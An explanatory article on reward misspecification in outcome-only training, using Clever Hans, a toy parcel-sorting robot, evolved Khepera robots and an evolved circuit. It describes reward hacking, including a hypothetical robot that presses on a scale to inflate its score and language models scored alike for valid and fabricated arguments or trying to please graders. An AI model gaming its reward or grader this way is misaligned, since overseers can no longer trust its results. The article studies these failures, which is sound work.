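# Reward misspecification when learners are rewarded only for observed outcomes

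## What it means to reward only the observed outcome

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. A learner acts, something scores the result, and the learner shifts toward whatever scored well. The designer chooses how to score results and leaves the learner to find the behaviour. An outcome-only reward depends only on an observed result, and many different behaviours can lead to the same result, including some the designer didn't intend. Reward misspecification is any mismatch between what is rewarded and what the designer wants. By 2020, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues had collected around 60 examples of artificial learners that satisfied an objective as literally stated without achieving its purpose (*Specification gaming*).

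### Clever Hans

In the early 1900s, a former mathematics teacher in Berlin named von Osten spent four years teaching his horse Hans arithmetic. He used wooden pins, a counting frame and a chart of numerals, much as an elementary school would, and Hans answered by tapping a forefoot. Von Osten rewarded right answers with a piece of bread or carrot. By 1904 Hans appeared to add, divide, read, spell, tell the date and recognise musical notes, even for strangers when von Osten was away. That September thirteen men, including a circus manager who knew the tricks of animal training, watched for signals and found none. They also ruled out unintentional signs of any familiar kind.

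The psychologist Carl Stumpf, one of the thirteen, then began a closer investigation, and his co-worker Oskar Pfungst ran the experiments. Hans's correct answers had nearly always come when the questioner knew the answer, so Pfungst tested him both with and without a questioner who knew it, as he describes in *Clever Hans* (1911). He showed Hans numeral cards and asked him to tap the number. Hans got 8 per cent right in 49 tests where only he could see the card, and 98 per cent right in 42 tests where the questioner knew it. Shown an 8, for example, Hans tapped 14 when von Osten did not know the card and 8 when he did. In another series, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered a second, so that only Hans could know the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right, compared with 29 of 31 when the men knew the totals.

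So Hans needed something from the questioner. To find out which sense it came through, Pfungst fitted him with large blinders, 15 centimetres square. Hans got 6 per cent of answers right when he could not see the questioner (2 out of 35 tests) and 89 per cent when he could (of 56). Pfungst separately counted another 11 tests in which nobody could be sure whether Hans had peered round the edge. With smaller blinders, over a third of the tests were doubtful in this way, and Hans got 72 per cent of those right. Anyone who counted them as "not seen" would have concluded that Hans did not need to see the questioner.

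Hans was responding to tiny movements that the questioners didn't know they were making. After asking a question, the questioner leaned slightly forward to watch the hoof, and Hans began to tap. When the expected number arrived, the questioner's head jerked slightly upward, and Hans stopped. Stopwatch timings showed fairly clearly that the jerk came before the stop for two questioners, but much less clearly for von Osten, whose movements were the smallest. Pfungst settled the matter by producing the behaviour on purpose. When he asked for 13 but stayed bent over until the count reached 20, Hans tapped 20 times. When he leaned forward without asking anything, Hans tapped anyway. Hans also tapped faster the farther Pfungst leaned, which explains why the horse hurried through large numbers, a habit admirers had taken as a sign of intelligence.

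Pfungst also proposed how Hans had learned this from being rewarded with carrots. Early in the lessons, von Osten would set out three pins, order three taps, and bend down to watch. At the third tap he straightened up without noticing. Hans sometimes stopped at that moment, and he got a carrot only when he did. The pins, balls and spoken words changed from lesson to lesson, but the movement at the end stayed the same. As Hans improved, von Osten grew less tense and the movement shrank until practised observers could hardly see it. This is a reconstruction, since nobody recorded those four years, but it is supported by the fact that von Osten's movements became coarser again for a while after the tests with blinders had disrupted Hans's performance.

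Von Osten was, on Pfungst's reading, entirely sincere. He paid for right answers and he got right answers.

### From policy to reward

The terms of reinforcement learning apply well to von Osten's training of Hans. The *agent* is the learner, here Hans. Its *policy* is the rule by which it turns what it senses into what it does. The *reward* is what it learns from, such as a carrot for Hans or a number for a machine. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes an artificial agent as learning a policy that maximises its cumulative reward over the long term. The *observer* is whatever measures the result and so determines the reward; it may be a person, an instrument, a program or another trained model. The *intended outcome* is the state of the world the designer wants, as distinct from what the observer registers. Von Osten wanted a horse that could do arithmetic, but what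 he observed was a number of taps.

The policy acts in its environment and produces a state of the world, *w*. The observer registers some part of that state, *O*(*w*), and a formula *R* turns it into a reward. The agent therefore receives only *R*(*O*(*w*)), although the designer cares about *w*.

Detail can be lost at two points between the policy and the reward. First, different policies can produce the same *w*. A horse that counted and a horse that watched heads would have tapped identically in von Osten's lessons, so even someone who observed every tap perfectly could not have told them apart. Second, different states of the world can give the observer the same reading. Dharna and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot whose reward depends on how little clutter is visible. The robot can put things where they belong, or it can push them under tables and into the wrong cabinets. The two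 rooms differ, but the camera does not capture the difference. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) describe the same problem for language models, where a scorer compresses many qualities into one number, so a valid proof and a fabricated argument may receive the same score.

Robotics has two terms for the gap between a policy and its visible result. *Using emergent modularity to develop control systems for mobile robots* (Nolfi, 1996) takes them from Sharkey and Heemskerk. A *distal* description gives behaviour as an outside observer would put it, in words like "approach" or "avoid". A *proximal* description gives the movement the agent makes in response to each sensor reading. The distal description of Hans is that he added three and four, while the proximal one is that he started tapping when a person leaned forward and stopped when the person's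 head came up. If the questioner does not know the sum, the proximal description is still accurate but the distal one is false.

This applies beyond the horse, because the distal description depends on the policy, the agent's body and the surroundings together. A change in the surroundings can therefore alter the description while the policy stays the same. For the same reason, a very simple policy can look sophisticated from outside if the complexity comes from the environment. Nolfi adds that an agent that moves partly chooses, by acting, what it will sense next, so some sensor readings may never occur. How the policy would respond to those readings has no effect on the result, and therefore none on the reward.

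Rewarding only outcomes means rewarding the distal description, which is the behaviour as an observer sees it. Any proximal rule, meaning any mapping from the learner's sensory inputs to its actions, earns full reward if it produces the right distal behaviour in the training environment. Responses that are never used in training are unconstrained. Engineers have often wanted this freedom. Nolfi objected that designers divide a task into "approach" and "avoid" because those units are natural to an observer, and then divide the controller the same way. In the networks he evolved for a small wheeled robot, the parts that formed did not match the observer's categories, and the robots performed better as a result.

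### How much of the solution goes into the score

Researchers in evolutionary robotics, Nolfi's field, have considered this choice for longer than most. An evolutionary algorithm starts with a population of random controllers, tries each one in a robot or a simulator, scores it, and fills the next generation with altered copies of the best. The scoring rule is called the *fitness function*, and it serves as the reward. *Fitness functions in evolutionary robotics* (Nelson, Barlow and Doitsidis, 2008) surveys the field's fitness functions and sorts them by how much the designer must already know about the solution to write them.

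Nelson and colleagues mainly distinguish *behavioural* terms, which measure how a robot is acting, from *aggregate* terms, which measure what it has accomplished by whatever means. If the task is to move about without hitting things, a behavioural term might reward the robot for turning when its front sensors detect something close. Nelson and colleagues point out that robots selected in this way are, strictly, evolving to turn when their front sensors fire, not to avoid obstacles. The designer believes that this turning will keep them off the walls. An aggregate function for a robot that gathers objects would count only the objects in the nest when time runs out.

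Between and around these two they place five more classes:

| Class of fitness function | What it scores | Designer's prior knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Error against known correct outputs | Very high |
| Behavioural | How the robot acts | High |
| Functional incremental | A simple ability first, then harder ones built on it | Moderate to high |
| Tailored | A mixture of how it acts and what it accomplishes | Moderate |
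| Environmental incremental | Performance as the surroundings get harder | Moderate |
| Competitive and co-competitive | Performance against other evolving robots | Very low to moderate |
| Aggregate | Success or failure at the whole task | Very low |

An aggregate fitness function is an outcome-only reward. The behavioural, functional incremental and tailored classes are kinds of *designed reward*, in which the designer rewards movements, steps or partial progress thought to lead to the result. A small change can turn an outcome-only reward into a designed one. If a robot must reach a lamp, rewarding it only for arriving is aggregate. Nelson and colleagues classify rewarding it for how close it gets as tailored, because this assumes that closer is better. That assumption can fail in a building full of corridors, where the way to the lamp may first lead away from it.

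Designers add such terms because an outcome-only reward may never start to work. If no controller in the first generation can do the task, every one scores zero, and selection has no basis for preferring one over another. Evolutionary roboticists call this the bootstrap problem, and Nelson and colleagues wrote in 2008 that because of it the field had, until recently, largely dismissed aggregate selection. The same problem occurs in NetHack, a dungeon game whose goal, called Ascension, is to bring an amulet back to the surface. A program can easily detect Ascension, but Dharna and colleagues explain that it happens too rarely for a learner to learn from that reward alone. Researchers therefore usually train on the game's score, which gives points for killing monsters, collecting gold and going deeper. In a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed in the early levels and killed monsters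 there over and over. The score had made learning possible but had also redirected it, much as bonus targets did for a boat that circled a lagoon instead of finishing its race.

Nelson and colleagues wanted robots to find solutions no designer had thought of, and were not particularly worried about robots cheating. They argued that behavioural and incremental functions mostly refine strategies the designer already had. They thought some form of aggregate selection seemed necessary for really complex behaviour. As one compromise, they suggested using a tailored function until the robots can do the task at all, even if badly, and then switching to plain success or failure, with the robots competing against one another.

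Their hope was reasonable, because an *unintended strategy*, a way of scoring well that the designer did not foresee, is not necessarily bad. When the Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, it played a move in the second game (Move 37) so unconventional that some players thought the operator had made a mistake. The move helped AlphaGo win the game, and people now study it. Krakovna and colleagues describe a spectrum from novel solutions like Move 37 to outright gaming, and they admit that there is no objective way to draw the line between them. On their account, whether the learner's inventiveness is welcome depends on whether the task specification was right, and the specification includes the training environment as well as the reward.

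### Sixteen ways to sort a parcel

A toy example shows the two ways an outcome-only reward can fail to pick out the policy its designer wanted. A robot at a conveyor belt senses whether each parcel is heavy or light and whether it is red or blue, then sends it left or right. With four kinds of parcel and two options for each, there are 2⁴ = 16 possible policies. The designer wants heavy parcels on the left and light ones on the right. An inspector who never makes a mistake rewards the robot for each parcel that lands on the correct side.

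In training, every heavy parcel is red and every light parcel is blue, so a policy gets full marks if it sends heavy red parcels left and light blue parcels right. Four of the sixteen policies do that.

| Policy | Heavy red | Light blue | Heavy blue (never seen) | Light red (never seen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort by weight | Left | Right | Left | Right |
| Sort by colour | Left | Right | Right | Left |
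| Left if heavy or red | Left | Right | Left | Left |
| Left only if heavy and red | Left | Right | Right | Right |

All four sorters earn the same reward, so the reward gives no reason to prefer sorting by weight, and a million more parcels of the same two kinds would not change that. On the two unseen kinds, the weight-sorter is right about both, the colour-sorter is wrong about both, and each of the others is right about one. Picking one of the four at random is equivalent to tossing a coin once for heavy blue parcels and once for light red ones, then sorting every parcel of each kind according to its toss.

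With two possible actions, each sensor state that training leaves out doubles the number of policies that earn a perfect reward. A robot with ten on-off sensors has 1,024 possible states. Even if training covers 1,000 of them, the remaining 24 allow 2²⁴ policies, or nearly 17 million, that earn the same reward.

Something other than the reward then has to break the tie, and it can be very slight. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 agents on what is essentially the parcel problem. The agents learned to reach a yellow line in a small maze, where pursuing "the yellow thing" or "the line" would have earned the same reward. In the tests, each agent met two objects, for example a green line and a yellow gem, and the experimenters recorded which it went to first. In one batch of 100 agents, they varied only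 the random seed, which sets a network's starting weights and the mazes it practises on. Many agents preferred the green line and others the yellow gem, and most were still good at getting through the maze.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek give a proximal explanation. An agent receives three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue, and a yellow object shows up in both the red and green grids. An agent could learn to find the line through either. Agents that had come to rely on green went for the green line, which looked to a spectator like a preference for shape. But colour and shape are distal properties, and training had never given the agents a reason to prefer one to the other. Preferences between a red and a green line accounted for only a bit more than half of the variation in the original colour-or-shape choice, and a few agents behaved in ways nobody could explain. Of 512 agents trained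 on a white line, one was highly competent but strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. The mazes were tiny, and the experimenters doubt how far the details carry over.

Researchers call this kind of failure *goal misgeneralization*, in which the agent stays competent in a new setting but pursues something other than what the designer meant. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), by Di Langosco and colleagues, treats it as a separate problem from misspecification because it can happen even when the reward is perfectly specified. The parcel tie is an example. The inspector made no errors, and the reward matched what the designer wanted on every parcel in training.

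The remedy is to train on cases where the policies act differently. Adding one heavy blue parcel cuts the four perfect policies to two, and adding a light red one leaves only the policy that sorts by weight. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) calls training situations *distinguishing* when the intended goal and its stand-in require different actions. Pfungst's cards were distinguishing trials, which he ran after the training was over to find out which policy the horse had. If von Osten had run them from the start and rewarded only correct answers, watching his head would have stopped earning Hans carrots, though Hans probably would not have learned arithmetic.

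It is harder to design trials that distinguish what a learner is responding to when the learner is a capable language model. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) notes that a model following its developer's intent and a model trying to please whatever grades it typically behave identically. It proposes a test that resembles Pfungst's, in which the model is made to believe that the developer and the grader want different things, and the experimenter observes which of the two its behaviour shifts towards.

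### When the wrong policy scores higher

The designer now replaces the inspector with a scale under the left-hand bin. The robot's reward is the scale's reading in kilograms at the end of each batch. A batch has five heavy parcels of 10 kilograms each and five light ones of 2 kilograms each. Sorting them correctly puts 50 kilograms in the bin and earns 50 points.

The robot also has an arm that can reach the bin. If it ignores the parcels and presses down on the bin with a force equal to the weight of 80 kilograms while the scale takes its reading, it earns 80 points. The designer didn't include pressing among the sixteen policies, having thought of the robot only as something that sends parcels left or right.

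The robot gets more reward for pressing on the bin than for sorting the parcels, even though the designer wants it to sort. Mixing the parcel colours will not help, since the robot can press on the bin whatever colour the parcels are. More training makes the problem worse, because each time the robot happens to press on the bin, the reward reinforces that behaviour.

This reward has a second flaw, which the robot can exploit without using its arm. Sending every parcel left puts 60 kilograms in the bin, which also beats correct sorting. Dharna and colleagues distinguish roughly these two kinds of case. In some, the scoring rule is wrong, so behaviour that is valid under the rule defeats its purpose, as when the robot sends everything left. In others, the rule might have been reasonable, but the environment contains an opening to exploit, such as a bin within reach of the arm. The usual repair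 is to rewrite the bad rule or close the opening, here by fencing off the bin. They acknowledge that the boundary is fuzzy, because the rule and the environment jointly define the task. For example, one could equally blame the pressing on a rule that rewards force when it should reward parcels.

Wang and colleagues define reward misspecification as any failure of the reward to preserve the order in which the designer's true objective ranks behaviours. *Reward hacking* is gaining high reward through such a mismatch without achieving the intended outcome. Skalse and colleagues formalised the underlying condition in 2022, and *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) restates it: a reward is hackable if, in some pair of policies, it ranks strictly higher the one that is strictly worse by the true objective. Pressing and sorting are such a pair, as are sending everything left and sorting.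 No two of the four policies that tied under the inspector are such a pair, at least on the training parcels, where all four did the job equally well.

The cleaning robot falls in between. A tidy room and a room with everything shoved under the table look the same to its camera, so they earn the same reward, though the designer clearly prefers the tidy one. This is already misspecification by Wang and colleagues' definition, because the reward doesn't preserve the designer's ranking, but this pair alone does not make the reward hackable by Skalse and colleagues' condition. The tie is unlikely to last, because shoving things under a table is quicker than putting them away. If the robot has limited time to clean, or a small penalty for using its battery, hiding the clutter scores strictly higher. Wang and colleagues argue more generally that optimisation drifts into an evaluator's blind spots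 because high scores take less effort to get there.

The distinction also changes what to expect from a better learner. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* treats training as a process that selects whatever produces well-rewarded behaviour. If several motivations would all earn the maximum reward, selection does not favour any of them, and the outcome depends on what the learning process favours for other reasons, such as simplicity or what the model absorbed earlier. If the reward is flawed, the intended motivation no longer earns the maximum, and selection works against it. The result may still be good. A robot that never presses on the bin during training will not learn that doing so is rewarded, and the same essay suggests that many current language models finish training without certain hacks for this reason. But this protection depends on the learner searching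 poorly. Krakovna and colleagues similarly concluded in 2020 that a weak algorithm may land near the intended solution only because it cannot find the intricate one that scores higher.

The designer cannot see any of this from the reward alone. In the parcel example, the robot that presses has a better training curve than the robot that sorts. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, advises recording the real task metrics separately from the training reward. Here, that would mean having someone check the bins.

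## Small robots evolved to find an object

In the 1990s, evolutionary roboticists were training real robots on scores almost as simple as the imaginary sorting robot's parcel count. Many used the Khepera, a round two-wheeled robot developed in Lausanne that is 55 millimetres across and weighs 70 grams. It has eight infrared sensors, six at the front and two at the back. Each emits infrared light and measures how much bounces back, so its reading rises as the robot gets closer to a surface. The sensors detect nothing beyond 4 or 5 centimetres.

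The controller is usually a small neural network. It multiplies the sensor readings by connection strengths, called *weights*, and uses the results to set the speed of each wheel. An evolutionary algorithm sets the weights. Nolfi used a typical procedure for a robot that had to clear objects out of an arena. He started with 100 networks with random weights. Each network drove a simulated Khepera for 15 trials of up to 200 actions, from random starting positions, and received a score. He made five copies of each of the 20 best networks, randomly changing about 1 per cent of the bits that encoded their weights. These 100 copies became the next generation, and he repeated the cycle 1,000 times, which took about ten hours on a workstation of the day. No network learned during its trials, so all the improvement came from copying the best networks with random changes.

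### Staying near a cylinder without recognising it

Nolfi gave a simpler task to a Khepera robot in a walled arena, 60 centimetres by 35, with one cylinder at a random spot. The robot had to find the cylinder and stay near it. According to Nolfi's *Behavior and Cognition as a Complex Adaptive System*, the robot was scored only on the time it spent close to the cylinder, not on exploring or avoiding walls.

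An observer would divide the task into three steps: explore until the robot finds something, work out whether it is a wall or the cylinder, then leave it or approach it. The second step looks difficult, because Nolfi found that sensor readings taken near a wall largely overlapped with those taken near a cylinder. *Behavior Emergence in Autonomous Robot Control* (Slušný, Vidnerová and Neruda, 2007) notes that networks mostly fail to tell such objects apart when they receive the sensor patterns without controlling the robot's movement.

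The evolved robots nevertheless solved the task every time Nolfi repeated the experiment. They drove forward, turned away from walls, and on reaching the cylinder stayed beside it, rocking back and forth or from side to side. A very simple network was enough. Nolfi, in *Evolving Emergent Behaviours*, shows one that connects six front sensors directly to two motors, which makes a dozen connections and leaves no room for memory. He summarises what it does in four rules:

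- If the sensors detect nothing, go forward.
- If the right-hand sensors detect something, turn left.
- If the left-hand sensors detect something, turn right.
- If the front sensors detect something, go backward.

None of these rules depends on what the object is. The robot behaves differently at walls and cylinders because the same movement has different consequences there. When it approaches a wall on its right, it turns left. Its right-hand sensors still detect the wall, so it keeps turning left until the wall is out of the way, then drives off. After a left turn near a cylinder, the robot's new position produces a sensor reading that triggers a right turn, and the right turn leads to a reading that triggers another left, so the turns keep cancelling each other out. When the cylinder is straight ahead, forward and backward movements alternate in the same way. Nolfi calls this a behavioural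 attractor, a cycle of movements that keeps the robot near the object.

An observer would say the robot tells walls from cylinders, but no step in its network does this. A programmer following the observer's three steps would have started with a classifier, which is the hardest part to build and turned out to be unnecessary.

The four rules leave out how sharply the robot turns for a given reading. Small differences in each turn add up, so a robot that followed the same rules but turned slightly differently might drift away from the cylinder. Nolfi concludes that even someone with a complete description of the robot, its rules and the arena could hardly predict the behaviour without watching it.

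Slušný and colleagues repeated the experiment in simulation with six kinds of network, and all of them produced the same back-and-forth movement. A robot earned one point for each step near the cylinder, but also half a point for each step near a wall. Over five trials of 500 steps, a robot that stayed by a wall could have earned 1,250 of a possible 2,500 points. The results they list range from 1,604 to about 2,390. The half-points rewarded unwanted behavior, but they did no lasting harm because staying near the cylinder still earned twice as many points.

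Unlike the robots that stayed near the cylinder, other robots did classify objects, using movement to tell them apart. *Evolutionary Robots* (Floreano and Urzelai, 2000) describes a Khepera with a gripper that evolved to pick up ping-pong balls. Its front sensors were also too coarse to separate balls from walls. The best robots drove backward until they detected something, then rotated on the spot to face it. As they rotated, the object passed across several neighbouring sensors, and the combined readings were enough to tell a ball from a wall.

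### Clearing the arena

Nolfi's arena-clearing robot had to grip each of five cylinders, carry it to a wall and drop it outside the arena. It needed to approach cylinders and avoid walls when its gripper was empty, and do the reverse when the gripper was full. Nolfi scored the robot on how many cylinders it dropped outside, with a much smaller reward for picking one up.

At first, robots carrying a cylinder failed to avoid other cylinders. Nolfi tried penalizing this, but placing a new cylinder in front of the robot each time it picked one up worked much better. Robots had rarely met a second cylinder while carrying one, so the penalty had seldom applied. As with the parcels that never appeared in training, the missing cases mattered more than how the score was defined.

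Nolfi compared five network designs. The simplest connected sensors directly to motors, the second added a middle layer, and the third added a form of memory. In the fourth, he divided the controller into two modules himself, one for an empty gripper and one for a full gripper. The fifth, which he called emergent modular, had two competing modules for each of the four motor outputs, and evolution determined when each module took control.

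He ran each design ten times. By the end, all but the simplest did well in simulation. He then loaded the best network from each run into a real Khepera, which had to remove all five cylinders without an error such as crashing into a wall or trying to grip it. Seven of the ten emergent modular networks succeeded. No other design succeeded more than twice.

The parts of these networks did not match an observer's categories, such as "look for a cylinder" and "carry it to a wall". In one of the most successful robots, only the right wheel used both of its modules, and both modules were active in every phase an observer could name. One module took over when an object was within about 3 centimetres and not too far behind the robot, although the exact region depended on the object and, slightly, on the gripper.

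Nolfi attributes this to the overlapping sensor readings. A robot can tell a wall from a cylinder in only a few positions. Everywhere else, it doesn't need to behave differently when its gripper is full, so a controller with separate "empty" and "full" modules has to learn the same responses twice. A second module helps mainly where nearly identical readings require very different movements.

The comparison is weakened by a difference in size, since the emergent modular design had 128 evolved parameters and the hand-divided one had 60. Nolfi considers the larger number a disadvantage because evolution had more possibilities to search, but the extra capacity may also have helped. The experiment shows that the hand-made division was not needed, but it is less clear how much harm the division did.

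### Robots that matched rats

An unexpected solution can also affect what scientists infer about animals. Researchers have commonly assumed that rats use complex cognition about the geometry of their surroundings to return to a learned location. Orazio Miglino and Henrik Lund tested this by evolving Khepera robots in the same conditions that experimenters had used for rats. Floreano and Urzelai report that the robots performed as well as the rats without this ability, relying on simple sequences of sensing and moving. Because of how the long and short walls were arranged, certain rotations made the robot likely to end up at the target wherever it started.

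The rats' success rate is not enough to establish that they reason about geometry, because a much simpler policy has the same success rate. As Floreano and Urzelai point out, this does not show that rats use the simpler policy. Miglino and Lund made their point by building robots that succeeded without the supposed ability, while Pfungst had made a similar point about Hans by removing the horse's view of the questioner.

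### Three questions to ask about a score

Floreano and Urzelai proposed three axes for comparing fitness functions. The axes are matters of degree, unlike the seven classes that Nelson and colleagues later used, and each can be phrased as a question.

*Does the score measure the causes of the behaviour or its effects?* They call the two ends functional and behavioural. For a walking robot, a functional score might reward the controller for making the legs oscillate at a chosen frequency, while a behavioural score would reward the distance covered. The functional score gives the designer more control over the gait, but it assumes the designer knows which oscillation works, and it may stop being right if a part wears out. The behavioural score tolerates worn parts, but the robot may crawl instead of walking. (The vocabulary is confusing here: this "behavioural" end is closer to what Nelson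 and colleagues call "aggregate".)

A score is internal if it uses only what the robot can measure, such as its battery level or sensor readings, and external if it needs information the robot doesn't have, such as its exact distance from an obstacle. External scores are easy to use in simulation, where the program has this information, but in a real arena they may require cameras or positioning systems.

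*How many constraints has the designer put in?* A score with many components is explicit, and one with few is implicit.

Floreano and Urzelai preferred scores that were behavioural, internal and implicit, and their experiment with predator and prey robots illustrates why. They scored the predator by how quickly it touched the prey, which the robots could time with their own clocks. Other researchers had scored simulated predators by their distance from the prey, on the reasonable assumption that a good predator gets close. By that measure, Floreano and Urzelai's time-trained predators did very badly. The prey was faster, so chasing it usually failed, and many of the predators instead waited beside a wall or attacked only when the prey was moving in a particular direction. A distance score would have given low scores to the predators that were best at catching prey.

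A score at the preferred end can still reward the wrong behavior. Floreano and Urzelai imagine rewarding a legged robot for sending current to its motors and keeping its belly off the floor. The robot can easily measure both, and neither prescribes a gait. But the robot might dance on the spot, because the score doesn't require it to go anywhere.

### What each term of a formula prevents

Two formulas for the Khepera show this kind of trade-off more exactly. Floreano and Mondada, in *Evolution of Homing Navigation in a Real Mobile Robot*, first wanted a robot to drive around a narrow looping corridor without hitting the walls. At each step they scored it by

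*V* × (1 − √Δ*v*) × (1 − *i*)

Here *V* is the average rotation speed of the two wheels, regardless of direction. Δ*v* is the difference between the wheels' speeds, counting forward as positive and backward as negative. The variable *i* is the reading of the most active infrared sensor, which is high when a wall is close. All three range from 0 to 1.

In their second experiment they dropped the middle term, leaving *V* × (1 − *i*). Four idealised behaviours show what each term does:

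| Behaviour | *V* | Δ*v* | *i* | Corridor formula | Shorter formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive straight, far from walls | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Stand still, far from walls | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Push against a wall at full speed | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Spin on the spot, far from walls | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The speed term rules out standing still, which would otherwise be the safest way to avoid walls. The sensor term rules out driving into a wall with the wheels still turning. The middle term rules out spinning, where the wheels turn at full speed in opposite directions and the robot goes nowhere. Because the formula multiplies the terms, a zero in any one of them makes the whole score zero. The square root makes the penalty large even for slight curves, so a speed difference of 0.04 lowers the score by 20 per cent.

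The corridor formula worked, and within about 50 generations the best robots were driving smooth laps without touching the walls. Although the formula was specific, it gave the same score for driving forward and backward. The robots evolved to drive with the six-sensor side in front, because those that led with the two-sensor side tended to get stuck in corners.

In the second experiment, Floreano and Mondada put a lamp in one corner of an arena and painted the floor beneath it black to represent a battery charger. The robot had a simulated battery that lasted 50 steps, about 20 seconds, and recharged instantly on the black area. They estimated that with the real battery the experiment would have taken about six years instead of ten days. The robot earned nothing while it was on the charger, and the formula did not reward finding it.

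The shorter formula allows spinning, and Floreano and Mondada acknowledged that a robot could do reasonably well that way. But they added up the score over the robot's life, up to 150 steps, and divided the total by 150. A robot that spun perfectly until its battery died would therefore score at most 50/150, or one third, while a robot that found the charger could keep scoring for three times as long. The limited battery now discouraged spinning, which the missing term had ruled out. If the battery had lasted all 150 steps, spinning in the middle of the arena would have been an excellent strategy.

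After 240 generations, the best robot drove around the arena at nearly full speed and returned to the charger with about a tenth of its charge left, less than two seconds before it would have stopped. It stayed there just long enough to turn around. From the same starting points, it avoided the charger when its battery was full and drove straight there when its battery was nearly empty. Floreano and Mondada had hoped for this homing behavior, although they did not include it in the score. They encouraged it through the environment, by making a longer life valuable and providing a way to extend it.

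### When every robot scores zero

The cylinder task avoids the bootstrap problem because a robot that happens to pass near the cylinder gets some reward, and one that stays longer gets more. A first generation is much more likely to get no reward when the reward depends on completing several steps in the right order.

Floreano and Urzelai used a task with this difficulty in *Evolutionary Robots with On-line Self-Organization and Behavioral Fitness*. A Khepera robot had to cross a black area at one end of an arena to switch on a lamp at the other end, then go to the lamp and stay under it. Its score was the share of its 500 steps that it spent under the lamp while it was lit, so crossing the black area earned nothing by itself.

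Two kinds of network began to score anyway, presumably because a few early robots wandered over the switch and then under the lamp by chance. A third kind scored zero in every generation of all ten runs. Floreano and Urzelai attribute this to how they had encoded its weights, which forced all the connections into a neuron to have the same fixed strength. Researchers can't find a cause like that from the score alone, because a robot that switches on the light and just misses the lamp gets the same zero as one that never moves.

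One response is to reward part of the task, as Nolfi did with his small reward for picking up a cylinder. Another is to start with an easier task and make it harder. But partial rewards do not always help. Floreano and Urzelai warn that a score with many components can be too demanding for a random first generation, and can trap evolution at a mediocre solution. Silva, Correia and Christensen (2016), in *Evolutionary Robotics*, describe a more radical approach, novelty search, which rewards a robot for behaving differently from its predecessors. In a maze, that might mean ending up somewhere no earlier robot had. The robots spread out through the maze, and one may reach the goal even though the score does not reward reaching it.

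### Solutions that fit one arena

Researchers put up with these difficulties because unforeseen solutions were much of what they wanted. Nelson and colleagues judged progress in the field partly by how little the designer had to know. They would have considered it a real advance to evolve a light-seeking robot from a score that contained less of the answer, but not to evolve one in half the computing time. Floreano and Urzelai likewise thought that a robot evolved under a detailed score can hardly show unexpected abilities.

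But an unexpected solution may depend on unexpected features of the training arena. Floreano and Urzelai themselves point out that evolved controllers are often simple because they exploit regularities in their surroundings, and that they may fail when those regularities change. The homing robot, for example, relied on the lamp, and with the lamp off it ended up circling in the middle of the arena as its battery ran down. When Floreano and Mondada added small obstacles from the start of evolution, the robots did not learn to reach the charger regularly. When they added the obstacles later, to robots that already knew the way, even the best robots could reach the charger from only a few starting positions after almost 1,000 hours of evolution.

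The light-switching robots provide a more direct test. Robots controlled by networks with fixed weights had evolved to drive in loops past both the switch and the lamp, which worked in the training arena, though not very efficiently. Floreano and Urzelai then transferred controllers to the Koala, a larger robot with six wheels and different sensors, and enlarged the task. A fixed-weight controller that they show averaged 0.07 over ten tests there, compared with 0.30 for one on the Khepera. They had also evolved networks that inherited rules for adjusting their weights during a trial, instead of the weights themselves. Examples averaged 0.50 on the Khepera and 0.32 on the Koala, where the robot still headed for the switch and then the lamp. So a robot can become less dependent on its training conditions while still being scored only on outcomes, at least across this one change. However, Pigozzi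 (2023), in *Harnessing the Power of Collective Intelligence*, still described current approaches in evolutionary robotics as lacking adaptability.

The more common precaution is to vary the arena during evolution or add noise to the sensors. Floreano and Urzelai point out that this requires knowing in advance what might make the solution fail. Miglino and Lund's robots depended on the arrangement of long and short walls. An experimenter who believed the robots had learned where the target was might have varied the lighting and the starting positions without changing the walls.

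## A circuit evolved to oscillate that became a radio receiver

The Khepera's sensors limit what an evolved policy can depend on. A robot that detects only reflected infrared light can hardly come to rely on radio waves. A bare electronic circuit has no such limit, because heat, stray charge and radio waves all affect transistors to some degree. Engineers normally design circuits so that these effects make no difference, but in the 1990s researchers at the University of Sussex left out those precautions. They let an evolutionary algorithm wire up real components and scored each circuit only on its output.

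### Ten transistors and a target frequency

*The ‘Evolvable Motherboard’* (Layzell, 1998) describes the board Layzell built for this work. It has a triangular grid of wires, about 1,500 electronic switches that can join them, and sockets for components such as transistors. A computer sets every switch on or off in under a millisecond, and the resulting circuit runs in real hardware rather than in simulation. Each candidate circuit is a list of switch settings, and there are about 10⁴²⁰ possible lists.

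Layzell used the board to evolve an oscillator, a circuit whose output voltage swings back and forth at a regular rate. Engineers usually set that rate with a capacitor, which stores charge, and a resistor, which controls how fast the charge drains. Slow oscillations need large capacitors, which are hard to fit on a chip. Bird and Layzell's *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* describes the aim as getting 25,000 swings a second (25 kilohertz) from ten transistors and no capacitors.

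At first Layzell rewarded only the frequency and amplitude of oscillation, amplitude being the size of the swings. But a network of transistors oscillates only if its voltages settle at precise values, which almost never happens by chance. This was the bootstrap problem again, so he decided to reward the amplitude of any output, even if it was just noise. For signals faster than 60 hertz (swings per second), the score became

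*a* + *k* × (*f*min / *f*max) × (*f*target − |*f*target − *f*|)

and for anything slower it was *a* alone.

Here *a* is the average amplitude, a term Layzell added to get evolution started, and *f* is the average frequency. The last bracket is largest when *f* equals the 25 kilohertz target, and it shrinks by the size of any error in either direction. The fraction divides the lowest frequency reading by the highest, so it equals 1 if the frequency is steady and less if it varies. The constant *k* comes from the measuring instrument, which converted frequency into a voltage and gave 3 volts at the target.

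A steady signal at 20 kilohertz would therefore earn 80 per cent of the maximum for frequency. A signal that averaged 25 kilohertz but varied between 20 and 30 would earn 67 per cent.

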